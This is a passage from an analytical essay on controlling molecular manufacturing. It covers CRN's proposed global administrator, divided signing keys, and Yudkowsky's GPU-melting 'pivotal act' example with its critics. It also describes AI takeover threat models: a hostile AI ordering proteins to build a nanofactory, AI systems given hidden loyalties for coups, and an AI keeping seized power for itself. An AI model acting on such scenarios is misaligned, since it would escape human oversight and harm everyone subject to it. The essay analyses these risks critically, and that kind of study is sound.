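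The administrator would also need people unless AI could replace them. An unlocked factory can make a million surveillance devices, but somebody has to decide which reports matter, repair the system and arrest the suspects. If that takes thousands of employees, they could refuse an order or make it public. Drexler's argument is therefore much stronger for assemblers and capable AI together than for assemblers alone, because an administrator with only assemblers would still depend on its staff, though it would no longer need most of the public.

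The public would depend on the administrator. Under the strictest version of CRN's scheme, a region that cut the connection to escape the administrator would lose its nanofactories. If it stayed connected, the administrator could still switch them off. Without the factories, people who relied on them for medicine and spare parts would soon be in trouble, and they couldn't build what they needed to resist.

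This threat becomes more serious as people give up other kinds of production. A country that received its first nanofactories last month would still have its old industry and could probably ignore the administrator, but one that had closed most of its conventional plants ten years earlier would be in a much worse position. The administrator's power would therefore grow as the scheme succeeded, and might be greatest long after public debate about the scheme had ended.

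Resistance would still be possible. Products already made would keep working unless they contained a remote switch. A government with nuclear weapons could threaten the administrator's headquarters, and any government might start its own secret project. The administrator would probably find it easier to dominate individuals and small countries than the largest powers, at least until its own weapons had become very advanced.

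### Why a world administrator might last

Phoenix and Treder eventually listed bad government among the possible catastrophes. *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk* (2008), their chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), gives "Destructive global governance" its own heading, alongside global war, economic and social disruption, radically enhanced intelligences, environmental damage and "ecophagy", a more technical name for grey goo.

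In the abstract of a conference talk, Treder and Phoenix write that the dangers of molecular manufacturing may require "some form of international regulation", and they include "worldwide oppressive governance" among those dangers. Regulation is supposed to help prevent oppression, but a body strong enough to regulate every factory in the world is also one of the more likely sources of worldwide oppression.

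In the book's next chapter, the economist Bryan Caplan of George Mason University considers how long such a government might last. In a 2005 summary at Econlib, he wrote that the best thing about the main totalitarian regimes was that they had not lasted very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives and began moving toward a market economy. In both cases a new leader relaxed a system that the old one had maintained by terror.

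Caplan therefore worried about anything that would solve the problem of succession, and about any movement toward world government. Foreign countries matter in his argument partly because they provide a comparison. Soviet officials could see that people in the West were richer, which weakened their confidence in their own system. Officials of a world government would have no richer country to compare theirs with.

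Econlib (2008) quotes Caplan's estimate of a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. In the chapter he lowered this to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and raised it to 25 per cent if it falls to one. He admitted that these were guesses, and they are useful mainly for showing how much he thought keeping separate countries reduced the danger. He warned that people who turn to world government to prevent global catastrophes could be preparing the way for something worse.

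CRN's administrator would not be a world government in Caplan's sense, because countries would keep their own police, schools and elections. Citizens could compare one country with another, but they could not see how a country fared under a different administrator, since all countries would have the same one.

Regular changes of leadership might not help as much as they did in Moscow and Beijing, because a change that could replace bad leaders with better ones could also replace good leaders with people who intend to stay. Suppose the administrator's board changes every five years, and each change carries a 2 per cent chance of bringing in people who abolish the next change. The chance of this happening at least once in a century is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about a third.

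*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, from the research and advice organization 80,000 Hours, takes the possibility of permanent totalitarian rule seriously but does not consider it likely. It warns that institutions created to stop the misuse of powerful technologies could centralize power, which totalitarian groups might then capture. But it points out that a regime trying to make itself permanent would face serious technical problems and resistance from its citizens and the rest of the world. With an administrator of molecular manufacturing, these obstacles are most reassuring at the beginning, while people still have other ways to make things.

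### Dividing the key

Cryptography offers a partial remedy, because no one person has to hold the signing key. In the simplest version, the key is the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each of three people receives a different point on the line. Any two of them can draw the line and find the key. One person alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere. Curves with more bends raise the number of people required, and more elaborate methods let the group sign a file without assembling the whole key.

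Suppose seven people hold shares of a signing key and any five together can sign. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least five are corrupt is about 0.02 per cent. With a single holder, it would be 10 per cent. ICANN, which coordinates internet names, already protects its most important signing key in a similar way. Staff can use the key only when at least three of seven volunteers from around the world are present.

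The low figure depends on the seven people being independent. If they all worked in one country, its government could arrest them at the same time. If they all came from the same small professional circle, they might make the same mistake. ICANN's volunteers protect something important, but nobody could use their key to equip an army, so people would put far more effort into bribing or threatening the holders of CRN's key.

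Divided control also makes refusal easier. If a design needs five of seven signatures, any three holders can block it, and on the same assumptions the chance that at least three are corrupt is about 2.6 per cent. Three holders with ties to the same industry could keep a cheap competing product out of every factory in the world. Requiring fewer signatures would reduce this danger but increase the danger of approving a weapon.

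The switch for shutting down factories remotely would need different rules. If five people had to agree before using it, a flawed factory might make thousands of unlocked copies while they discussed it. But if one person could use it alone, that person could threaten to shut down a country's factories. A reasonable compromise would let one person stop a factory for a few hours and require the whole group to agree to anything longer.

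None of this would restrain an administrator that already had an unlocked factory. Such a factory wouldn't check for a signature, so it would make no difference how many people held the key.

### Checking the administrator from outside

Inspectors would have to look for those unlocked factories. Phoenix's interlateral organization would have inspected military programmes, but governments would also have to inspect the organization itself to restrain the administrator. Their inspectors would be looking for a machine about a metre across, in buildings where the staff had legitimate reasons to keep secrets.

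Electricity use might give inspectors some warning. On Phoenix's energy budget of about 1,300 kilowatt-hours for each new factory, if one unlocked factory and its copies doubled in number every day, they would need an average of about 28 megawatts on the tenth day. A large industrial plant uses that much, so it might attract little attention. By the fifteenth day they would need nearly 900 megawatts, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. Inspectors who watched the power supply would have a good chance of noticing an attempt to build a secret industry, but only a few days to act on it. An administrator that wanted a few hundred small weapons could stop copying long before then.

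Inspectors would also need instruments, and the best ones would come from nanofactories. If the administrator approved the designs, it could delay the instruments or learn what they could not detect. The governments that sent the inspectors would therefore have to keep an independent way of making their equipment, which would leave them with a small part of the capability that the administrator was supposed to control.

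Public review of designs would help prevent misuse of the ordinary factories. Every locked factory could reject a file unless it had been in a public catalogue for, say, thirty days. The administrator could still sign a weapon design, but people would have a month to notice before a factory could build it. Phoenix's volunteers would be well suited to reviewing the catalogue, since their code is to publish everything and distrust authority. Public review would conflict with the Guardians' belief in secrecy, which has some merit here because publishing the design of a defence would help people who wanted to defeat it.

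Reviewers would have to examine the factory's design with special care. In 1984 Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed how a compiler, the program that turns readable code into machine instructions, could add a secret way into other programs. It could also add the same trick to new versions of itself, leaving no trace in the readable code. Similarly, someone who hid a second key in the first nanofactory might be able to pass it on to every later factory, even if the published design looked perfect. Checking for this would mean taking finished factories apart and comparing them with their plans, preferably with tools that no nanofactory had made.

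Appointing several administrators would reduce the danger from any one of them, but the effect would depend on how they divided the work:

- If any administrator could approve a design for the whole world, the least careful one would set the standard. With ten of them, each having a 1 per cent chance per year of approving something disastrous, the combined chance would be almost 10 per cent per year.
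- If all of them had to agree, each would have a veto. Such a system would work much like a divided key.
- If each controlled the factories in its own territory, no administrator could disarm the whole world. But each could approve weapons for its own side, and Gubrud's arms race would begin again among the administrators.

Giving each administrator its own territory comes closest to ordinary international politics. It protects people best from a world tyranny but worst from war. A combination might be better, with local administrators approving household goods and a larger group controlling weapons and anything able to manipulate molecules. The larger group would still make the most dangerous decisions, but it would have much less power over daily life.

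### Development in the open

The most direct way to avoid an all-powerful administrator is to have no administrator, but in 2002 Phoenix thought that a completely unrestricted nanofactory was a very bad idea. Newswise quotes his warning that criminals could send "smart bugs" to spy on people or torment them until they paid protection money, and that careless users could produce enough tiny litter to destroy the environment. Distributing control of the technology among governments would risk the arms race that Treder expected.

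Treder also feared bad controls. In *A Time to Prepare*, published by IEET, he wrote that in a struggle between anarchy and oppression, the one sure loser would be "we the people". CRN's administrator was meant to avoid both.

Phoenix had earlier preferred a single international programme, but by 2014 he favoured gradual development in the open. In his interview with GiveWell, he compared a secret government project with a public community of "makers", hobbyists and academics working in loose cooperation or competition. He thought the makers' work would be less likely to destabilize relations between countries because it would be slower and have no military component.

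Phoenix's model was RepRap, a project the engineer Adrian Bowyer started in 2005 to build a 3D printer that could print its own plastic parts. Phoenix suggested that a funder hire a few scientists to design inexpensive kits of tools and projects for hobby groups. The most likely route would start with DNA, which can fold itself into planned shapes, and would then add tiny motors. Hobbyists would also need better ways to see their work, since an ordinary light microscope can't show objects much smaller than 100 nanometres.

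Phoenix saw a reasonable chance that makers, with a well-planned start, could build atomically precise objects about a thousandth of a millimetre across within five years. The tools would not multiply exponentially. He didn't expect makers to produce a nanofactory soon, because it would take too many resources and too much coordination.

Much of this plan's safety comes from the makers' slowness, because their tools can't give anyone an overwhelming lead while they can make only specks of material. But the makers' findings would all be public, and a government could use them to shorten its own secret project. If makers had already solved half the problems, the last and most dangerous part might take much less than the ten years Phoenix allowed for a secret project, and other countries would have less time to notice it. Open development would probably help several governments reach that point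 at similar times, which makes a single dominant power less likely and Gubrud's race more likely.

Misuse by individuals is harder to answer. One weapon Phoenix had in mind was a mosquito-like machine that could deliver a deadly substance. If he was right that nanofactories give attackers the advantage, spreading the technology widely would enable more people to attack than anyone could reliably protect against.

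He took some comfort from biotechnology, which has many dangerous uses that people have not pursued, and from gasoline, which sounds frightening but has not become a major weapon in ordinary hands. These are fair reminders that most people don't want to hurt anyone. But gasoline can't make more of itself, and dangerous biology still takes skill and patience. Using a mature nanofactory would take much less of either, since its owner could download a design.

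Phoenix was too uncertain to recommend the maker route without further study. He wanted the experts who checked his analysis to decide whether a secret government project would probably lead to a devastating war, and whether the technology was too dangerous for makers to develop at all. Open Philanthropy was also very uncertain about how to weigh the benefits of faster progress against the risks.

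He changed his mind about development, and makers could in principle still agree to put a lock on the finished machine. But they would have little chance of enforcing the agreement, because in an open community anyone could take the published plans and leave the lock out. A single secret project could at least try to put the lock in every nanofactory, starting with the first.

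## Molecular manufacturing as a proposed tool for stopping rival AGI projects

A secret project that put a lock in the first nanofactory would use its lead to limit later nanofactory projects. Some writers on artificial intelligence have imagined that the first group to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) might use nanotechnology to stop rival AGI projects. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. These writers feared that an AGI with the wrong goals could kill everyone, so a careful group that built one safely would have achieved little if a careless group could build another six months later.

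Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the best-known example of what the careful group might have to do. The group would release nanomachines to find and melt the chips used to train AI. He never proposed doing this, but one small team would then have the kind of power that earlier writers on molecular manufacturing had feared. He acknowledged this when asked how the team would survive.

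### What counts as a pivotal act

Yudkowsky and his colleagues call an action on this scale a pivotal act. In conversation, they usually mean an action that ends the period in which any developer's AGI could cause a catastrophe. On Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI safety, the page *Pivotal act* defines the term more broadly as an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. According to the essay *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, this definition dates from 2015, but the term spread quickly only after MIRI released a set of conversations in 2021. The essay's author thinks most people learned the term from context.

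Arbital's page defines the term strictly because researchers might otherwise stretch it to cover whatever they already wanted to study. For example, someone could argue that a paper on unemployed lorry drivers helps prevent an arms race, since unemployment slows growth and slow growth makes countries more hostile. The page excludes such a paper, along with curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis.

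The page compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences, AIs far more capable than people. A red ace is a good outcome and a black ace is a disaster. Dealing continues until an ace appears, so it doesn't matter how many other cards come first. Increasing the share of aces that are red from 10 to 90 per cent would be pivotal, while increasing it from 50 to 51 per cent would be highly desirable but not pivotal.

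One of Arbital's examples is a limited AI that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed. Each would get about 27 years of thinking time per day and could work on AI safety without rushing. Another example is preventing anyone from creating a hostile superintelligence, preferably only temporarily and with acceptable collateral damage. Arbital lists nanotechnology as a route to such acts. It considers a unified world government that closely monitored dangerous technologies only a borderline case, so even CRN's administrator might not have qualified.

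### Why the first AGI would need a large task

Yudkowsky explained his reasoning to the AI researcher Richard Ngo in a written conversation in September 2021. He assumed that, at best, only a very few groups would have AGI for three months to two years. After that, too many would have it, and one of them would make its system powerful enough to destroy the world. The early groups would have to use that time to prevent this.

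The next year, he wrote that an agreement among the leading groups to hold back would only lengthen the interval unless progress in both chips and software stopped everywhere. He also thought the act would require AGI, because if people could do it without AGI, they could do it now, and he knew of no act they could do now.

He therefore looked for the least dangerous task that was still large enough. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes a system that carries out limited orders, each of which takes a bounded amount of effort. The alternative, a "Sovereign", would pursue long-term goals on its own. The limited system might be easier to make safe because it could check with its users, would have to be only as powerful as the task required, and wouldn't need a complete account of human values.

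One version, meant for work on nanotechnology, would understand matter very well but model human minds barely or not at all. Yudkowsky thought it lethally dangerous to have an AI design nanosystems, but less dangerous than having it write AI code or model human psychology in detail. Ngo suggested having the AI speed up research on alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably do what people intend. Yudkowsky answered that this would require the more dangerous abilities, and that anyone who could manage it safely should do some other pivotal act first.

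An obedient AI, however, makes its users more dangerous. Arbital's page on task-directed AGI names "moral hazard" as the obvious disadvantage of such systems, because they may tempt their users in ways that a Sovereign would not. The temptation lasts as long as people keep giving the AGI orders, whereas with a Sovereign it comes mainly during development.

### The chip-melting machines

Yudkowsky's example was to build self-replicating nanosystems that could operate in the open air, and use them only to melt all GPUs. Developers train large AI models on thousands of GPUs (graphics processing units), which are chips that do many calculations at once. In a later exchange he added that the nanosystems would have to prevent anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU. This would suspend AGI development "indefinitely pending an unlock".

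Destroying every chip factory with nuclear weapons would not count, because within a generation people would rebuild the factories or better algorithms would make AGI possible on the old chips.

The example requires at least five things:

1. Somebody has to design a working replicator, which nobody has ever done. Yudkowsky assumed that the AGI would do this.
2. Somebody has to build the first one with existing equipment. An engineer who joined a later discussion expected this to take months or years of waiting for parts, finding faults and starting again.
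3. The machines have to spread over the whole planet without hurting people or damaging vital infrastructure, and survive bacteria along the way.
4. They have to recognize a GPU and leave other electronics alone.
5. They have to keep people from rebuilding, however governments respond.

Melting the chips would be much easier than finding them and making the ban last. A large AI chip contains about 1.5 grams of silicon, and heating and melting that much takes roughly 4.5 kilojoules, which the chip uses in six or seven seconds at full power.

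The machines in Yudkowsky's example would also have to copy themselves in the wild, which Freitas and the Foresight Guidelines had opposed in the earlier debate.

He called the act unrealistic. The machines would have to work in the complicated open world, so he thought making them safe would take far more alignment work than the easiest pivotal act he knew of. He used the example because it required roughly as much power as a real pivotal act would (in 2022 he called it a mild overestimate), and because it was about as far outside acceptable politics. If somebody was outraged, he could answer that he didn't plan to carry it out.

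This was a reasonable way to discuss a frightening subject, but Yudkowsky did not describe the easier act in these discussions, so readers can't check whether it would give its operator less power over everyone else. He did say that it, too, was politically unacceptable.

### What the critics asked, and what Yudkowsky conceded

When MIRI published the conversation in November 2021, readers raised several practical objections. The first was that ordinary processors can do much of the same work as GPUs. One reader recalled research in which a large group of ordinary processors had matched the GPUs of the time. Melting every GPU might therefore slow AI development without stopping it, unless the machines destroyed ordinary processors too. Destroying more computers would slow AGI further, but it would also do more damage to the economy, which uses computers to run its supply chains.

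Chip designers would also respond. They could study how the machines distinguished permitted chips from forbidden ones, then design an AI chip that passed. One reply was that the operators might need further moves, but that in such a scenario they would be able to make them. That is probably true, but each move would add to the list of things they had to destroy.

Another reader asked how a swarm would know what a computer was. A rule against anything performing more than 10¹⁵ operations a second would need an exception for people, since some estimates of the brain's computing power are about that high. It would also miss a project that spread its work over many small machines, as SETI@home did when it used volunteers' home computers to search radio signals for signs of alien life. If the swarm inspected 20 billion devices and wrongly identified one in a million, it would destroy 20,000 by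 mistake, and the errors would add up because it would have to keep inspecting for as long as the ban lasted.

One reader objected on political grounds that the nearest government would arrest the team as soon as it acted, seize the AGI and use it for something else. The reader asked whether Yudkowsky expected a major government to support the team.

He could not see how anyone would realistically get into this position, even if the alignment problem were already solved, and he didn't expect the owners or governments of the large AI laboratories to go along with a deliberate pivotal act. He found it easier to imagine Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, forming an isolated team or making an emergency pact with Singapore than to see how anyone would align the AI.

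In the same reply, he conceded that if somebody could make nanomachines that searched the whole Earth for GPUs and melted them safely, it was "probably not very much harder to tell those nanomachines to melt other things". The operators could also demonstrate that ability as a credible threat.

The reader was still sceptical about Singapore because larger governments would be tempted to seize the AGI and its team from a small country. The country would also face enormous legal and diplomatic pressure after destroying so much of other people's property. A reply suggested that Singapore would be a less attractive target if it had an ally that could find and melt arbitrary objects. Everyone else would fear the same ability that protected the team.

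By 2022, Yudkowsky had made the reaction of governments part of the task, so an act that ended with somebody bombing the team's servers would count as a failure. In a discussion that year, one defender suggested that the AGI could build a rocket and a Moon base with at least ten years of supplies before any chips were melted. The team would then be out of reach and wouldn't need an AI that could predict what soldiers or politicians would do. He also thought it plausible that the whole world would give in for ten years or so after such an overwhelming display of force. A critic replied that the plan seemed to mean escalating a conflict with every major military power and winning.

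The critic was right that the plan required a decisive advantage. A team that can ban an important technology everywhere, and enforce the ban against the wishes of every government, has such an advantage whether or not it wants one. The team's defenders expected it to use that advantage for one purpose and then let humanity take its time deciding what to do next.

### Limits on targets, time and command

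The builders could try to ensure this by limiting the machines. Each could carry a fixed description of a GPU and have no way to receive a different description. Nobody, including the operator, could then turn the released machines against radar sets or power stations.

But chip designers would keep changing their chips until the description no longer matched them. To keep up, the operator would have to send the machines new descriptions or release new machines. Sending new descriptions would also let the operator choose new targets, and releasing new machines would require keeping the factory that made the first ones. A fixed list therefore restrains the operator only if they are willing to let the ban lapse.

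An expiry rule could limit the number of copies. Each machine would carry a counter that drops by one each time it copies itself, and would stop copying when the counter reached zero. If the first machine's counter started at 60, the swarm could never exceed 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, machines. That is more than 2,000 for each square metre of the Earth's surface, but the whole swarm would weigh at most about 32 kilograms if each machine weighed no more than one of Phoenix's nanoblocks. A machine that could travel and search would be much heavier, but a limit strict enough to prevent runaway growth could still allow a search of the whole planet.

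The counter would be useful against accidents, as long as no copying error disabled it. It would do less against a dishonest operator, because somebody would have to decide whether to release a new batch when the old one expired. Requiring other governments to approve each new batch would give them a check on the operator, but only if the operator couldn't make one without them.

Command could also be divided among several people, possibly from rival governments. As with a signing key, the machines might accept a new target only if five of seven people approved it. But they couldn't approve every chip. In a discussion on Arbital, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that an AI that needed people for every medium- or long-term decision would quickly become impractical. The seven could approve a class of targets, but they would have to trust the software to decide what belonged in it.

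Somebody would also still control the AGI, and dividing command over the first swarm would achieve little if the AGI would design a second for whoever gave it orders. Yudkowsky told Ngo that nobody could build a system that was very good at driving red cars but unable to drive blue ones, though it might be possible to build one that refused to drive blue ones. Likewise, an AI able to design machines that melt GPUs could design machines that melt something else. Protection would have to come from the AI refusing to do so, and the people who trained it to refuse could probably train it to comply.

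Each limit can restrain a machine, but the operator could still make a different machine, much as CRN's administrator could with an unlocked factory.

CRN's locked factory would at least be easier for outsiders to live with than a swarm of chip-melting machines, because it stays in one place and builds nothing until its owner asks. If its software wrongly rejects a harmless design, the error delays a useful product such as a water pump, whereas a chip-melting machine's mistake might destroy a computer in an intensive care unit. A government can refuse to have the factory, unplug it, or take one apart to see what it does, but it can't refuse a swarm that is already in its air. Even examining a hundred captured machines wouldn't show whether others had a longer target list.

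If a nuclear power's data centres failed and it found these machines in the wreckage, it could not know whether the computers in its missiles were next. Gubrud thought a country might reasonably treat hidden devices like these as an attack, and this country would have a reason to use its missiles while they still worked. The machines' operator could accept that risk or disable the missiles at the same time as the data centres. Disabling the missiles would mean that an action meant to stop AI projects also disarmed every nuclear state.

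None of this shows that an operator would abuse its position. If Yudkowsky is right that everyone will otherwise die, even several years under a fairly bad operator would be better. But the case for the plan depends on being almost certain that he is right, and on the AGI working as intended the first time anyone uses it for something so dangerous. The team would have taken control of the world unnecessarily if he is wrong, or lost control of it to the AGI if the AGI doesn't work as intended.

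### Critch's objection to planning such an act

Most of these objections concern what would happen after the machines were released. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that the plan would do harm long before then. He was writing about organizations that intended to use AGI to shut down all other AGI projects by force, even if the force was nonviolent. By force he meant violating, or threatening to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. His examples included hacking, AI-written media campaigns, and tiny robots that would find and destroy AI hardware without directly harming anyone.

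Such an organization would have to hire people willing to take a hostile attitude toward the rest of the world. Critch expected other institutions to stop trusting it. As it grew, its staff would begin to suspect newcomers of disloyalty. If it ever had a powerful technology, its members would feel pressure to use it before competitors could stop them, even if waiting would be safer.

If one company planned to destroy other companies' hardware, the others would have to get AGI first to keep any control over the future. Some of their employees might also fear for their physical safety, since an attack on hardware could go wrong. Critch thought both concerns would make these companies more desperate and lead them to take more risks.

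He accepted two of the premises behind pivotal acts: that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world allowed careless projects to continue after the first safe one, one of them probably would cause it. He denied that the first team therefore had to stop them itself. He thought the team would probably develop other surprising capabilities before it had AGI, and could show these to influential outsiders who hadn't believed they were possible. The outsiders could then help to bring in regulation.

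Critch thought humanity should develop some hardware-destroying tools, such as electromagnetic pulse devices that damage electronics without a nuclear explosion, for use against an AI that had escaped or a country that was developing AGI unsafely. But he objected to AGI developers planning to build them.

Two months later, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he described how several institutions might share the work. His example was an "AI immune system" combining a much more secure internet with a network of pulse emitters that would shut down equipment apparently running rogue AI. Different states and companies would design the emitters, build them and install them in their own territories. No single organization would change the whole world at once, so nobody would have the same reason to panic.

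Yudkowsky had written that "there are no pivotal weak acts", meaning that an AI too weak to be dangerous couldn't stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. Critch agreed, but thought this was a good reason for no single actor to try to stop everyone else.

### Replies from defenders of pivotal acts

Yudkowsky answered that Critch's alternative sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked how the "world global dictatorship" running the emitters would monitor every computer, what it would do to countries that refused, and who would control the drones if it used them to enforce its decisions. He wrote that he had chosen to talk about burning all GPUs to be frank that these things were scary.

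These are fair questions, and they are much like the ones people asked about Drexler's active shields. Other readers raised two more concerns. If an emitter in the United States detected a suspected rogue AI in China, firing at it could look like an act of war. Also, a system complicated enough to recognize rogue AI would probably be complicated enough for a capable AI to hack.

Even given Yudkowsky's questions, Critch's version would have the advantage that if each country owned the emitters on its own territory, no operator could shut down every other country's computers. The drawback is that any country could switch off its own emitters and let its AGI projects continue.

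John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, doubted that demonstrations would persuade governments to act. Biologists had already shown how to make viruses more dangerous through gain-of-function research, and people had proposed many rules, but the world had not banned it. He thought this was an easier case than AI because everybody knows what a plague is and no large industry depends on the research. Yudkowsky made the same comparison and told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first.

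Wentworth also objected that Critch had listed the problems with a unilateral act without showing that they were worse than those of persuading all the major governments to act together. Wentworth believed that aiming for a unilateral act raised the chance of success by several orders of magnitude, even after allowing for how rivals would react. Critch replied that nobody could judge the act apart from the intentions leading up to it, because building the organization would itself cause fear and panic.

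Wentworth was right to ask for a comparison, but he didn't provide one either. "Several orders of magnitude" is a strong claim about two things nobody has tried, and he based it partly on governments' failure at something different.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI accepted that shared processes were worth considering. He objected to treating pivotal acts as shameful, because if one proved necessary, the people carrying it out should have spent years discussing it openly. He also argued that a plan unlikely to cause harm itself may still be likely to be followed by harm. When US regulators restricted COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the danger from faulty tests, but he thought the shortage of tests did much more damage. Similarly, an AGI project that refused to act might do no harm itself but leave everyone in danger from the next project.

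One critic compared AI safety to nuclear power station safety, which comes mostly from many layers of protection and only occasionally from a heroic rescue. He estimated about a 2 to 5 per cent chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution.

Another participant suggested a compromise in which nobody should found a company in order to commit a pivotal act, but a well-meaning team that happened to be able to commit one should do so. He acknowledged the danger that a team might act before it was sure of its own AI, but asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to be biased in judging this.

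Even an honest team could wrongly conclude that its AI was safe enough for a pivotal act. Yudkowsky expected five more groups to have the necessary capability within two years of the first. If each of the six had an independent 10 per cent chance of making this mistake, the chance that at least one would make it would be about 47 per cent. The most optimistic team would decide for everyone. The teams would also have a personal interest in judging their own AI safe, because whoever acted first would gain power over the others.

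### MIRI's move toward a treaty

In 2025 and 2026, MIRI publicly argued that governments should stop AGI development together. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes halting dangerous advances in AI until developers can proceed without catastrophic risks, while letting people keep using existing safe applications. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict dangerous research and the scale of AI training. Because the members wouldn't trust each other, verification would be an important part of the agreement, including tracking AI chips and checking how they are used.

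MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an informal version from May, warns at the start that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares had written a book on the danger, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The book's website offers *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* to illustrate provisions that governments might use, with the caution that its writers are not policymakers or experts in international law.

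None of these proposals relies on nanotechnology. They still focus on the chips, but inspectors would count them, so nobody would need to melt them. Compliance is easier to verify than with the bans on molecular manufacturing that Reynolds criticized, at least for now, because only a few factories can make the most advanced chips and a large data centre uses as much electricity as a city.

That advantage could shrink if better algorithms let developers do the same work with fewer chips. The limits would then have to become stricter, and eventually inspectors would be looking for projects small enough to hide. The treaty's restrictions on research are meant to delay this, but research is harder to monitor than data centres.

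A treaty might also need force behind it. In *Time* magazine in March 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. A coalition of major powers already has the aircraft to do this, so only a small team acting without governments would need something as exotic as chip-melting nanomachines.

The coalition would still have great power over everyone outside it. Its two leading members could restrain each other, whereas nobody could restrain a team on the Moon. But a small country would have little protection if the two agreed to use the inspections for other purposes. An international body would decide when to change the rules, including when to allow more advanced AI. Whoever controlled that body could grant the "unlock" that Yudkowsky mentioned, and the same questions would arise about who appointed and inspected its staff.

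Nanotechnology still appears in Yudkowsky's argument about why AI is dangerous. In 2022 he imagined a hostile AI emailing DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then persuading someone to mix the proteins into a crude first nanofactory. In this version the AI is the first to have the technology, and no person controls it. He called nanotechnology a lower bound on what such an AI could do, so his warning doesn't depend on molecular manufacturing being possible. Christiano has described people losing control to AI without mentioning nanotechnology.

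### Seizing power with AI alone

Other recent work is about people who might use AI to take control of a country. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought warn that this could happen even in established democracies. They think leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to try.

The danger they describe comes from AI systems that surpass the best human experts in weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence. Nanofactories could be one result of better weapons development, but the argument works without them. It has three parts:

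- Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them. Coups usually need the cooperation of many people, who can refuse.
- Somebody could give AI systems a hidden loyalty that would be hard to detect, even after other people had begun to rely on them.
- A few people could have exclusive access to the most useful systems and use them to gain more and more power before anyone noticed.

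The first part makes Drexler's warning about states that could "discard people" more immediate, because it requires no assemblers, only AI and the weapons and equipment the government already has. It also removes the limit that Gubrud thought a country's supply of people imposed.

The remedies that Davidson and colleagues suggest resemble some of the proposals for controlling the administrator. They want AI projects to enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several groups. They also want governments to oversee those projects more closely and to buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent provider, so that a secret loyalty in one company's AI could not compromise all of those systems.

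A team preparing a pivotal act would have to reject much of this advice. It would need exclusive access to the strongest AI and would need that AI to follow its orders even when every government objected. Forethought lists singular loyalty and exclusive access among the main risk factors for a coup. The team could accept an audit and keep rules against misuse, but it couldn't share the system widely without revealing its plan to possible opponents or giving them the means to carry it out themselves.

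Sharing, however, would give more groups access to advanced weapons design that they could misuse, which is the problem that made CRN want a lock. Letting others use a system is safer than giving them copies, because the owner can still monitor what they ask it to do, but the owner then keeps some of the control that sharing was meant to remove.

A few people may also be able to take control without a coup. In a December 2025 interview, Hadshar said that slower changes could be just as dangerous, including growing economic inequality and people losing the ability to understand what is happening. Neither would need a new weapon or a single decisive act.

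A reader of the Forethought paper argued that coup plotters would face another problem. They would have to trust their AI to seize power for them, and they couldn't easily have other people watch it while it did so. If the AI had goals of its own, it would have an excellent opportunity to keep the power for itself. A team that asked an AGI to fill the air with nanomachines would run the same risk.

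## Whether the technology can be built, and how suddenly

Locked factories, overnight arsenals and chip-melting machines all require a working fabricator. The laws of physics might not allow one. Even if they do, there may be no practical way to build one with today's instruments, or any practical way might be so slow and public that nobody gains much of a lead. If any of these doubts is right, the domination argument fails. People who call molecular manufacturing "feasible" often mean only that physics allows it, which is the easiest of these claims to defend.

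### Drexler's argument from physics

Drexler made his technical case in *Nanosystems* (1992), based on his MIT doctoral thesis. A ribosome, the molecular machine that makes proteins in living cells, joins amino acids in whatever order a strand of RNA specifies. Programmable construction with molecules is therefore possible, at least in water and with soft biological materials. Drexler wanted to do it with stiff, diamond-like machinery in a vacuum.

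He needed stiffness because heat keeps every part of a machine shaking. A part typically shakes by √(kT/s), where kT is the thermal energy (about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature) and s is the part's stiffness. An arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre would shake by about 0.02 nanometres, well under the distance between bonded carbon atoms, which is about 0.15 nanometres. An arm a hundredth as stiff would shake by 0.2 nanometres and would often hit the wrong atom.

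Drexler summarised the chemistry in an exchange of letters that Baum introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (2003). In a flask, a reactive molecule can bump into anything around it. A machine could prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the molecule away from every site except the chosen one. Once the machine held the molecule in place, vibration would bring it against that site more than a trillion times a second. Drexler calculated that with suitable molecules, each device could carry out about a million reactions a second, as reliably as a computer switches bits.

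Smaller machinery would also work faster, because its parts would travel shorter distances. Drexler used such arguments to derive the performance figures that Open Philanthropy lists, including a one-kilogram product in less than 10,000 seconds, or under three hours. A whole production system could double in the same time. The fast doubling in the domination argument has its technical basis in that figure, which describes a mature machine rather than the first one built.

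### Smalley's objections

Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize, was Drexler's most prominent critic. *Engines of Creation* had first interested him in nanotechnology, but in 2001 he rejected the book's central device in *Scientific American*. The article's subtitle, as given in a Foresight Institute reference list, was a question about how soon people would see Drexler's tiny robots, followed by "The simple answer is never."

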